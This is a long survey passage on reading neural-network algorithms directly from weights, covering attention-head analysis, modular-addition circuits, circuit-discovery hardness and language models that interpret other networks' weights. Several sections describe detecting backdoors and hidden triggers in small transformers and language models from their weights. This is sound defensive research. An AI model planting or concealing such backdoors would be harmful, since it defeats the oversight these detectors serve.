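Copying is one of many things a head might do with a token. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extend the same kind of table to 20 relations, including country to capital, word to first letter and English to French. Their method, MAPS, takes a list of pairs (s, t) for a relation, such as ("France", "Paris"), and computes

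score = share of pairs for which t is among the k highest entries for s

For most relations and models, k is 10 out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A head counts as implementing the relation if its score is at least 15 per cent, a threshold that Elhelo and Geva chose after comparing trained heads with randomly initialised ones.

They then ran the models to check whether the tables predicted the heads' behaviour. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the score from the weights and a similar score from the head's outputs was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals, but 0.44 for matching a work to its location. For a word's last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could also attend to the rest of the prompt.

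They also switched off the heads that scored highest for a relation, up to 150 heads in most models. In Pythia 12B, this cut accuracy on capitals from 97 per cent to zero, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 95 per cent. Accuracy on other tasks stayed at about 90 per cent, so the capital heads were not important for every task. For copying, accuracy fell only from 100 to 68 per cent, which suggests that other parts of the model can copy too.

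MAPS found all the name-copying and capital heads that earlier studies identified in two versions of GPT-2. It also found 25 further heads with similar operations in the smaller version and 46 in the larger. These may take part in tasks that nobody has examined, but a high score alone does not establish that the model ever uses them. MAPS reads only the OV matrix, so it can show what a head would pass on from "France" but not when the head attends to it. It also cannot describe operations that don't reduce to pairs of tokens, and it finds fewer heads in the early layers, where activations may not yet correspond to output words.

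A tree detector needs something similar for images, and CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, provides it by representing images and text in the same space. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) use this shared space to describe the heads in CLIP's image half without showing it any images. They split each head's OV matrix into singular vectors, which are pairs of input and output directions ranked by how strongly the head connects them. They then describe each output direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases from a large list. The phrases for one head's strongest output direction include "late december", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter" and "winter buds".

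This is fairly close to recognising something tree-like from weights, although the method has to run the text half of CLIP on the list of phrases. The method describes a direction the head can write, which could represent winter in general, and doesn't show how earlier layers detect the trees. The search is also designed to favour phrases similar to those already chosen, so a coherent description is partly a product of the method, and one also has to check how well the phrases reconstruct the direction.

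It is also unclear whether singular vectors are the right directions to describe. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that in a toy model they come to match the features a head uses, up to the number of dimensions the head has. In a real model, proving that a singular vector matches a feature requires already knowing how the model represents that feature. The paper therefore tests indirect predictions, such as that a few singular vectors should account for most of a head's attention to a given token.

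### Circles in addition networks

Small networks trained on arithmetic avoid many of these difficulties, because researchers can define the task exactly and check every input. Addition modulo p wraps around like the hours on a clock, so with p = 12, 8 + 7 gives 3. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113.

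The algorithm they found places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. The network then combines the positions of a and b:

cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

together with the matching formula for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. Using several frequencies at once makes the right answer stand out more clearly from its rivals.

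If a network works this way, the weights that turn numbers into vectors should consist of a few regular waves. A Fourier transform can test this by splitting the weights into waves of different frequencies. Random weights would spread over all 56 possible frequencies. In the trained network, a handful of frequencies made up nearly all of the weights, and the network still worked when the researchers removed the others.

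However, there is another way to add with circles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that take the average of the two positions where the first algorithm multiplies their coordinates. The horizontal coordinates add up to

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

This depends on the sum a + b, as it should, but also on the difference a − b. On a 12-hour clock, 3 and 9 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle. The average of 2 and 8 is also the centre, even though their sum is different. With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the signal is still weak for pairs that are nearly opposite. The network can compensate by using other frequencies, at which the same pairs lie elsewhere on the circle.

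Both algorithms produce the same circles in the first weights and the same answers on nearly every input. Someone who knew only the multiplication formula would have found the pattern they expected in a network that averages. Zhong, Liu and colleagues told the two apart with two checks that require running the network: whether the strength of the output depended on a − b, and how it responded to small changes in the two positions.

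### Three readings of one kind of network

The same problem led to a longer disagreement over networks trained on groups. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. Combining two rearrangements gives another, and the network has to learn which one. Addition modulo p is a simpler example in which the order of the two operations makes no difference.

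Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a generalisation of the circle algorithm. Mathematicians can represent each element a of a group by a matrix ρ(a), in such a way that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. The network would look up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them to get ρ(ab), and score each possible answer c by

trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For addition, ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle wa, and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), the earlier score times two. The signature is that the weights consist almost entirely of entries from a few such sets of matrices, and this is what Chughtai and colleagues found.

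Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, saw the same concentration in similar networks but read a different algorithm from it. In a simplified version, suppose the network has to apply rearrangement b and then a. Let u be the slot where b puts card 1, and let v be the slot from which a takes the card for slot 3. Card 1 ends up in slot 3 exactly when u = v. Two units can test this in the same way as the first layer of Geiger and colleagues' equality network, by computing

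max(0, u − v) and max(0, v − u)

Of the 120 rearrangements, 24 put card 1 in slot 3, and such a set is called a coset. The network can combine many tests of coset membership to compute the complete rearrangement without multiplying matrices.

The two accounts predict the same signature because any quantity that depends only on where a rearrangement puts card 1 is a constant plus a combination of entries from one particular set of 4×4 matrices. Weights that store u or v will therefore look as if they store parts of ρ(a) and ρ(b), however the network uses u and v afterwards.

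Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, examined the disagreement further by asking what could be proved from each explanation. They found more structure in the weights. Within each set of matrices, the units use a small set of vectors that the group's operations only rearrange. They turned this description into a procedure that takes a network's weights and computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy over all inputs. If the description leaves out something important, the guarantee becomes weak or useless.

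For the five-card group, the procedure ran three times faster than checking all 14,400 pairs of inputs, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that their description captures something the others missed, though more than half the networks lack such a strong guarantee. This kind of test was also possible only because the researchers knew the exact task and could list every input.

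### A hash function hidden in a network

The trading firm Jane Street gave puzzle solvers a complete neural network, including its weights, and asked them to find out what it computed. The network returned 0 for almost every input text. Jane Street's account follows a student called Alex, who began by examining the weights.

They were all integers, which training practically never produces, so someone must have built the network by hand. The last layer had 48 inputs in three groups of 16. The layer before it repeated the same weights three times, with constants that increased by 1 from one group to the next. Alex worked out that for each of 16 values v the network was computing

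max(0, v − x − 1) − 2 max(0, v − x) + max(0, v − x + 1)

where x is a fixed number that one can read from the constants. If v = x, the result is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If v is one larger, it is 0 − 2 + 2 = 0, and it is also zero for every other integer. The final unit added up the 16 results and subtracted 15, so it gave 1 only if all 16 values matched. Alex had recognised an equality test without needing to run the network, although the argument depends on knowing that the values are integers. With v = x + 0.5, for instance, the expression gives 0.5.

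The rest of the network had about 2,500 linear layers and was too complicated to trace by hand. Alex simplified it by merging units that only passed a value along, which reduced about 2 million nodes to 75,000, and then worked out the largest value each remaining unit could take. Both steps still relied on reasoning from the weights. He then gave the simplified network to a program that searches for inputs satisfying a set of logical conditions, but the program could not find a solution.

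Alex made progress by thinking about why somebody would build such a network. A good puzzle would need a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and hash functions, which turn a text into a short scrambled code, are a standard example. The widths of the layers repeated exactly, in 32 blocks of 48 layers, and ChatGPT told him that common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation. This suggested a hash function but didn't identify which one, so he ran the network on some texts and compared the values near the end with the results of several hash programs, of which only MD5 matched.

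Someone who already suspected MD5 might have found a more specific signature in the weights, the 64 published constants that MD5 adds during its calculation. Alex instead matched the network's units to the variables of MD5 by recording their values during runs and searching each block for the same sequences.

This showed that the network did not quite compute MD5, since it gave the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters. The first seven layers calculated the length of the text but stored large lengths incorrectly. A length of 384 bits should have become the four bytes 128, 1, 0, 0, but the network stored 384, 0, 0, 0. Jane Street had not known about the error, and the repeated blocks, the equality test and the match on short texts did not reveal it, because all three were consistent with MD5.

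The error did not help solve the puzzle. The constants in the second-to-last layer contained the hash that the input had to produce, and Alex found the answer, two English words separated by a space, by trying combinations of words from a large enough list.

### Starting from a list of possible parts

Alex had to guess the algorithm before he could look for it. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of elementary operations that could be useful for a class of tasks, and measures how much of each a network's weights contain. The tasks involve finding something earlier in a text and using it, as induction heads do.

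An attention head in their list can match a token to itself, match it to a partner it has memorised, compare positions, or attend to an earlier position. It can apply these operations to the original tokens or to information that earlier heads have moved. Each operation corresponds to a particular matrix, or direction in the space of possible weights. A transformer with two layers and one head in each has 28 such directions, and an induction head needs just three of them:

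1. The first head attends to the previous token.
2. The second head matches the current token against what the first head has moved.
3. The output reads the token that the second head retrieves.

A fourth direction covers the case where the network has memorised which token goes with which. Projecting the trained weights onto the 28 directions gives a strength for each. This part of the method uses only the weights. To find which directions matter, Musat and colleagues repeatedly remove the one whose removal does the least harm, and stop when the error on a fixed batch of examples would exceed a limit. This requires running the network many times.

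They tested the method on two five-layer transformers trained to follow a chain of two associations, such as from a to b and then from b to c. Each network had about 32 million parameters, and the list contained 1,428 directions.

| Version of the network | Accuracy, first network | Accuracy, second network |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 0.938 | 0.906 |
| All 1,428 directions | 0.953 | 0.906 |
| Directions kept by the search | 0.922 (7 directions) | 0.844 (5 directions) |
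| Only the four expected for the algorithm | 0.594 | 0.719 |

Discarding everything outside the list did no harm, so the list included everything these networks needed. Both networks contained the four directions that the textbook algorithm requires, but with only those four, the first network answered correctly less than 60 per cent of the time. The remaining directions reduced attention to irrelevant tokens. An analyst who stopped after finding the four expected directions would have recognised the algorithm but poorly explained how the network reaches its accuracy.

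The main attention steps also occurred in layers 1, 3 and 4 of the first network but layers 1, 2 and 3 of the second, so a search for the algorithm in fixed layers would have missed it in one of them. The setting is also unusually favourable, because the networks contain only attention layers and the theory assumes that tokens have perpendicular vectors and that each head writes to its own fixed set of directions. Ordinary language models do not satisfy these assumptions exactly, and a projection only partly describes weights outside the list.

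A network that implements an algorithm usually has that algorithm's signature, so a missing signature can rule the algorithm out, provided that the search allows for different layers, rescaled weights and features spread over several units. Finding the signature is rarely enough to identify the algorithm, because it tends to reflect one ingredient that several algorithms share. For example, circles are useful for both multiplying and averaging, and many functions besides MD5 repeat the same block of computation. To identify the algorithm, researchers had to run the network on chosen inputs or, as Wu and colleagues did, prove what its weights would compute on every input.

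## Searching for an algorithm automatically

People found most of the algorithms described so far by studying one network until a pattern made sense. An automated search would take a description of an algorithm and a network's weights, and report where in the network the algorithm is, or that it is absent. The program could search for a match directly, or a second model could learn from examples to recognise one.

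### Fitting a small graph into a large one

An algorithm's graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it. A placement p assigns a different unit to each node, so that

for every arrow i → j, the weight from p(i) to p(j) meets the algorithm's condition

For a tree detector with a trunk unit, a foliage unit and a combining unit, the condition might be that both weights into the combining unit exceed 0.5. Deleting every connection that fails the condition reduces the search to deciding whether a small graph occurs inside a large one. This problem, called subgraph isomorphism, is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time method for any one of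 them could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

If the detector spans two layers of 512 units, there are 512 choices for the trunk unit, 511 for the foliage unit and 512 for the combining unit, which makes 133,955,584 placements. A computer can check them all quickly, or check far fewer by looking only at each unit's strongest inputs. But an algorithm with ten nodes has about 10³⁰ placements among 1,000 units. In a dense network, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, so only the condition on the weights can rule out placements. If that condition only required both weights to be positive, about 33 million of the three-unit placements would pass in a random network.

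All this assumes that each variable has its own unit. Automated methods usually make a similar assumption, that each of the smallest parts performs only one operation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* notes that this assumption helps them scale to large language models. The assumption fails for the car detector spread over dog units.

It can also fail without any superposition. Between the layers of a transformer, information passes along as a vector that later layers read with weighted sums. Let t stand for trunk and f for foliage, and suppose the network stores u = t + f and v = t − f instead. A later part that needs only the trunk computes

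t = u/2 + v/2

and appears to combine two inputs. A part that adds trunk and foliage reads only u and appears to use one. Matching coordinate by coordinate gets both wrong, although the network computes exactly what it would with t and f stored separately. There are infinitely many such recodings, so the search no longer has a finite list of placements. The eigenvalue test for copying heads avoids the problem, because it multiplies all the matrices from input token to output token and any recoding in between cancels out. It produces a summary of one head, however, and doesn't locate a larger algorithm.

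### Why small subcircuits are hard to find

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied a related search that doesn't start from a named algorithm. In one version, the goal is to find at most u units that give the same output as the whole network when everything else is deleted. This version is local if the outputs must match on given inputs, and global if they must match on every possible input.

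Finding small subcircuits is hard because a fast method would also solve the clique problem, which is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a crowd contains k people who all know each other. It can be turned into a network with one unit for each person and one for each pair of acquaintances. An input unit switches on all the person units. Each pair unit adds the outputs of its two person units and subtracts 1, so it fires only if both are present. The output unit fires only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair units do. If k = 3 and the whole network fires, any subcircuit of eight units that also fires must consist of the input, the output, three pair units and three person units. Three pairs of acquaintances among three people means that they all know each other.

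Adolfi and colleagues classified many such searches in networks of ordinary layered units:

| What to find | On given inputs | On every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| At most u units that reproduce the output alone | NP-complete | Complete for a class above NP |
| At most u units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most u units that produce a chosen output when given values from another run | NP-complete | NP-hard |
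| A working subcircuit of any size, with one unit known to be indispensable | Polynomial time | Open |
| Units that fire on one list of inputs but not on another | Polynomial time | Open |

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every NP-complete problem. Accepting a subcircuit somewhat larger than the smallest doesn't help, because the approximation methods that Adolfi and colleagues considered also fail. Restricting the search to shallow networks doesn't help either.

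The problem in the fourth row is easy because it can be solved by deleting units one at a time. The whole network gives the right output and an empty one does not, so at some step the output must become wrong. The subcircuit just before that step works, and it needs the unit that is deleted next. It may still contain many unnecessary units. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method also removes one component at a time, which would explain why it finds subcircuits that work on the test inputs but include unnecessary parts or fail on other inputs.

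The last row covers a simple tree detector. Someone who has pictures with and without trees can run the network on all of them and keep the units whose activations separate the two groups. Labelled inputs make the search easy, which helps explain why researchers rarely search without them.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks might be easier to search than networks built to encode crowds. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. For local searches, one can also translate the problem into a list of logical conditions and solve it with existing programs, which often work well in practice.

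### What the hardness results assume

An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time method unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most researchers believe P ≠ NP, though nobody has proved it.

The results for shallow networks need a stronger assumption. Trying every group of k people in a crowd of n takes roughly nᵏ steps, which is 10³⁰ when n = 1,000 and k = 10. A method that took 2ᵏ × n² steps would need only about a billion. The assumption is that clique has no method like this, where k affects only a factor separate from n. Problems at least as hard as clique in this sense are called W[1]-hard. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding small sufficient subcircuits is W[1]-hard even when the network's depth, the size of its weights and the size of the subcircuit all stay small.

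None of their results assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which an OpenAI model refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis concerned 3SAT, the problem of finding yes-or-no values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions on up to three variables each. It held that the time needed must grow like 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above zero. The model found an algorithm whose running time, as Aaronson (2026) reported on his blog, grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). This grows more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ for every c above zero but faster than any polynomial, so the conjecture that P ≠ NP and the NP-hardness results are unaffected.

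The refutation weakens the case for the assumption about clique. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* explains that a method of the 2ᵏ × n² kind for clique would lead to a 3SAT algorithm that the hypothesis ruled out. Such 3SAT algorithms now exist, so that argument no longer supports the assumption. Their existence doesn't show that clique has a fast method, because the implication runs only from clique to 3SAT.

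More precise bounds are no longer supported either. In lecture slides, Pilipczuk used the hypothesis to show that no clique algorithm can replace the exponent k in nᵏ with one that grows more slowly than k, even if the running time may include any separate factor that depends on k. Deriving a similar bound for subcircuits from the acquaintance network would now require another argument.

### Training a second model on examples

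One can build many networks with known contents and train a second model to identify these contents from the networks' weights, instead of deriving a signature by hand. The second model then has to identify the same contents in networks it was not trained on.

Very different lists of weights can describe the same network. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the output. Two hidden layers of 32 units allow (32!)² orderings, or about 7 × 10⁷⁰. With rectified linear units, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. An automatic reader that relies on the order of the weights may therefore fail on a network it would recognise in another order.

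Designers can show the reader each network in many random orders, or sort the units by some fixed rule first. They can also build a reader whose answer cannot depend on the order. For a network with one hidden layer, let aᵢ be unit i's incoming weights, bᵢ its constant and cᵢ its outgoing weights. The reader can compute

answer = h(g(a₁, b₁, c₁) + g(a₂, b₂, c₂) + …)

where g and h are functions it learns. Since the order of terms doesn't affect a sum, it doesn't affect the answer. Deeper networks need a more elaborate design, because reordering one layer changes the rows of one weight matrix and the columns of the next.

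The reader also needs examples with reliable labels. Ordinary training doesn't supply those labels, so researchers would have to work out by hand which algorithm each network had learned. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by turning a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language for describing what transformers compute.

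Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a second network to turn weights produced by the compiler Tracr back into programs. Hannes Thurnherr and Kaspar Riesen later did the same. Their network reproduced more than 30 per cent of the test programs exactly, and over 70 per cent of the programs it wrote were equivalent to the originals. Both projects recovered algorithms from structure alone, but the structure was unusually tidy. Tracr follows the same rules every time, so a second network can learn how it lays out each operation. A network that learned the same program from data would not necessarily follow that layout.

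### A reader that simulates and a reader that diagnoses

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra and colleagues trained their reader on small transformers that had mostly learned from data, rather than on compiled weights. They first tested whether a language model with 3 billion parameters could compute a target network's output from the target's weights. Each target had one layer and eight-number vectors, and had to memorise a random table of tokens and classes. The reader received each row of a weight matrix with a label for the matrix it came from. Every training step used a new target, so the reader could not rely on memorising weights. Each target started from fresh random weights, which made every ordering of its hidden units equally likely, so the training examples included varied orderings without a designer having to add them.

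The reader's accuracy at multiplying a matrix by a vector stayed near 10 per cent, the level of guessing, for about 2,000 steps and then jumped to 92 per cent. When Kabra and colleagues had it simulate a block of two matrices with a non-linear step between them, accuracy stuck at 45 per cent. The block adds its result to its input, and the reader had learned to rely on the input alone. A classifier that used only the input and ignored the weights also scored 45 per cent. To prevent this, the researchers had the reader do one matrix multiplication at a time, five for each run of the target, while ordinary code did the rest. The combination reached 99 per cent on new targets.

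For the diagnostic phase, they trained a reader on about 4,400 targets to answer 17 fixed questions, such as whether a network has dead units. Some targets were healthy or random, and the others had harmless defects such as added noise or enlarged attention weights. The defect most like a backdoor made a particular token push the network towards a particular class wherever the token appeared. The test set had 50 clean networks and 50 with backdoors.

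The researchers compared the reader with hand-made statistics on four kinds of backdoor (a score of 0.5 is again guessing):

| Backdoor | Total size of weights | Statistic aimed at attention weights | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Same, with the weights disguised against such statistics | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
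| Trigger in first position, very weak | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The reader did much better on backdoors that the statistic was not designed for. In a separate test that used only first-position triggers, it detected 94 per cent of backdoored networks but wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean ones. At these rates, if one network in 100 had a backdoor, about 21 of every 22 alarms would be false. The test networks also had the same size and design as the training networks and differed only in their contents.

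Kabra and colleagues tried teaching the diagnostic reader to simulate first, which should have helped if the reader worked by following the computation. The overall score fell from 0.81 to 0.73. It rose from 0.89 to 0.97 for ordinary first-position triggers but fell from 0.77 to 0.50, which is chance level, for weak triggers. The questions were about properties such as the size of weights, which a reader can answer without working out what the network does. The researchers did not test whether a much simpler model trained on the same defects would have done as well.

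### Language models as untrained readers

A month later, general-purpose language models appeared to do something similar without special training. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT introduced the term "weight-space programming" in a post on 2 November 2026. They used it for language models that directly read and write the weights of other networks. They reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read a small network's weights and tell which game it had learned to play, and could also write a game-playing network from scratch.

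Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated several of the experiments in a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra wrote a network for the game Breakout with 20,486 weights, only 815 of them nonzero. The researchers gave the weights to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in separate sessions, with the rules of the game and a Python environment, and told both models not to run the network. Each produced a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The programs showed that two units track the ball's direction and four predict where it will land, which matched the design Astra had described when writing the network.

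Both models also recovered the behaviour when told nothing about the game. They even recovered the flaws of badly playing networks that other models had written, so they were not just describing sensible play. This is the most complete recognition from structure in any of these experiments, but the structure was put there deliberately. In a Breakout network trained in the usual way, nearly every weight is non-zero and half are smaller than about 0.08, whereas Astra's non-zero weights had a median size of 10 and mostly made units switch fully on or off.

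Astra and Opus 5.5 also did well on trained networks when asked only to name the game. Each was right in all 12 attempts, three runs on each of four networks, but fell to chance when Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights within each matrix. The answers therefore depended on how the weights were arranged, not just on their sizes or on the prompt, but the models may not have recognised a procedure for playing.

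The inputs were a 10×10 grid, and the prompt listed which inputs stood for the player, moving objects, targets and obstacles. Training does not correct the weights of an input that is never active, so they stay near their small starting values. The sizes of the first-layer weights therefore give a rough map of where each kind of object appeared. A person can easily see Pac-Man's maze on such a map, or Breakout's paddle along the bottom row.

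To find out whether Astra could read more than the map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games:

- For Whac-A-Mole, it named the game in all three runs and found the nine holes, but said that the player catches a mole by stepping on it. In fact the player has to choose the "no-op" action.
- For a game in which an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it, it described the movement and the target correctly but missed that the ship fires the bullets. It called the game Frogger every time.
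- For a shooting game in which the player stays on the middle row, one run in three inferred that "up" and "down" fire shots, because those actions had strong weights but the player never moved up or down. It gave this 64 per cent confidence.

An earlier, less trained Whac-A-Mole network had learned to use only six of the nine holes. Astra found exactly those six, so its result clearly came from that particular network. But except in the one shooting-game run, Astra recovered where things happened in the games and not how they worked.

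Larger networks were harder. Astra was given two language models with 190 million parameters as plain text and had to pick the one with a backdoor without running code. It was right in all 10 runs when the harmful examples had been mixed in throughout training. It based its choice on some rare tokens whose weights had been trained in one model but not in the other. It took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish that the backdoor made the model produce. When the harmful examples came only in a short final stage of training, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, a result that guessing would match or beat about 17 per cent of the time. It never found the trigger.

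In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) found a similar limit across 42 tasks with networks of 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. The best language models could read small networks and write working controllers without running them, but could not repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

### What the reader has learned

A language model can name a network's dataset correctly from the weights, from familiarity with common datasets, or from both. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, separated these sources using image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters. Opus 5.5 received the weights as text, with no tools and no class names. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, it named the dataset with 90 per cent confidence. It also found that the output weights separate outputs 0,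 1, 8 and 9, which are vehicles in the standard class order, from the rest, which are animals.

Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, leaving the network otherwise unchanged and just as accurate. Opus 5.5 found the new grouping but kept the class names from the standard order, so it interpreted automobiles and trucks as deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly. This was a single run, but mistakes on other datasets also fit the explanation that Opus 5.5 found the grouping in the weights and recalled the names from memory. It mistook Japanese characters for the digits of MNIST, a better-known dataset, and a 99.6 per cent accurate classifier of satellite images for one of animal photographs. It labelled the output for trees, which a "green" feature favoured, as "frog".

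The tree detector's weights contained enough information to connect its output with greenness, but a model that expected animals still misidentified it. Ahmed notes that the model reported reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling the layers between, where most of a tree detector would be. Following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be too much for any reader, so the test doesn't show what the model could do with a calculator.

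Simpler networks allow a fairer comparison with a hand-made signature. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained networks with 433 parameters to decide whether a radiotherapy request needs a physicist's attention. Four written rules determined the correct answer. In some training sets, one rule applied only when another also applied, so the network learned to ignore the first. Other networks learned a shifted threshold or a hidden trigger. Given the rules and the weights but no tools, Opus 5.5 identified the broken rule in all 15 networks with an ignored rule or a shifted threshold, and in one of the three with a hidden trigger.

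It was not simply guessing from the rules. Without the weights, it picked the same rule as the likely failure in all three attempts, and predicted the opposite mistake from the one the networks made. But each of the 15 flaws was visible in single units. An ignored rule leaves weak weights on its inputs, and measuring those weights found every such flaw without a language model. For the shifted threshold, a unit with constant b and weight w on the relevant dose switches on at

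dose difference = −10b/w

because the network divides doses by 10. In the three faulty networks this came to between 2.5 and 2.7, where other networks had 0.03 or less. Opus 5.5 did the same calculation. Nusrat and Nusrat chose their statistics knowing which flaws to expect, whereas the model had to choose a suitable check for each network, so it had learned something more general than one signature.

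It was much less reliable at recognising that nothing was wrong. Of five healthy networks, it cleared two unprompted, cleared a third only when forced to answer, and never reached a verdict on a fourth. In the fifth it reported a fault that did not exist, and its proposed repair made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. A broken rule may show up in one unit, but confirming that a network follows all four rules requires accounting for every unit that could affect the answer.

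## Choosing the random network to compare with

Jenner's rarity claim depends on how one produces the random network, which can change the probability a great deal. Take the edge detector with 8 in the centre and −1 in the eight cells around it. If one draws nine new weights from a bell curve centred on zero, their signs match the filter's with probability 1/512, as before. If one shuffles the filter's own nine weights instead, the 8 lands in the centre with probability 1/9. Both figures are correct, but 1/512 includes the chance of drawing one positive and eight negative weights, whereas shuffling guarantees that mix and leaves only the position of the 8 to chance.

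A null model is a procedure for generating random networks to compare a finding with. The probability that a random network contains a given structure is undefined until we specify the null model.

### What each null model keeps

Researchers have several common ways to produce a random counterpart of a trained network:

| Random counterpart | What it keeps | What a difference from it suggests |
|---|---|---|
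| Fresh initialisation | The architecture and the rule for drawing starting weights | Training had some effect on the structure |
| Bell-curve weights with matched mean and variance | The architecture, and the average and spread of each weight matrix | The effect is more than a change in the overall size of the weights |
| Shuffled weights | The exact weights of each layer, in a new order | The arrangement of the weights matters |
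| Random rotation of a layer's activations | All lengths and angles between activation vectors | The structure depends on particular units or directions |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything the network had learned up to that point | Later training added to the structure |
| Same training with shuffled labels | The architecture, the images and the training procedure | The structure depends on how the labels relate to the images |

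Training often leaves a network with a few large weights and many small ones. Such a network will differ from a freshly initialised one on almost any measure that is sensitive to weight size, whether or not it contains a recognisable algorithm. Comparing the network with a shuffled copy of itself rules out weight size as the explanation for a difference, but it can also discard real evidence. If training gave a filter one large positive weight and eight small negative ones, that mix is part of what the network learned, but the comparison can't detect it because shuffling the weights within the filter leaves the mix unchanged.

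To test Jenner's training-data claim, one would instead have to train networks on photographs without trees, as Xu and colleagues did without faces.

### Counting the random networks that score as high

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks have similar problems, and proposes a test:

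1. Choose a score for how well an explanation fits, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Produce B random networks from the null model.
3. Apply the whole method to each of them and compute the same score.
4. Calculate

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

If the trained network were another draw from the null model, its score would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the B + 1 scores, and p would be 0.01 or lower no more than 1 per cent of the time. With B = 99, p is 0.05 if four random networks score at least as high as the trained one, and 0.01 if none do.

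With 99 random networks, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01, however well the trained network scores. If none of the 99 matches, one can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 3 per cent of random networks would match. A p-value of one in a billion would require almost a billion random networks. Sampling alone is therefore unlikely to show that matches are as rare as Jenner had in mind, and one would have to calculate the probability from the null model instead.

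Step 3 also requires the analyst to repeat the search on every random network. Suppose someone looks through 512 filters and reports one with a positive centre and eight negative neighbours. The chance that at least one of 512 random filters has this pattern is

1 − (511/512)⁵¹² ≈ 0.63

So about 63 per cent of random layers would pass the same search, and the finding is not surprising at all.

The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained on a network's activations. In one experiment, probes on every layer of the language model BERT did much better than guessing at predicting whether film reviews were positive or negative, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with fresh random weights. When the task was to label parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information,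 because much of it is already in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

Another experiment separated these two sources by keeping the trained word vectors and randomising only the layers after them. It used probes on the small language model Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and after the random layers the figure fell to about 38 per cent. The last layers of the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above this baseline. With 100 random models, the smallest p-value the test can give is 1/101. Converting the 25 standard deviations into an astronomically small probability would mean assuming that the scores follow a bell curve that far out, which 100 models can't show.

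### Are trained networks more modular?

Probes use activations, so they bring in an input distribution. Modularity is a property that one can measure from weights alone. A network is modular if its units form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured this with the normalised cut, or n-cut. For each group, one divides the weight of all connections that leave the group by the total weight attached to its units, then adds up the results:

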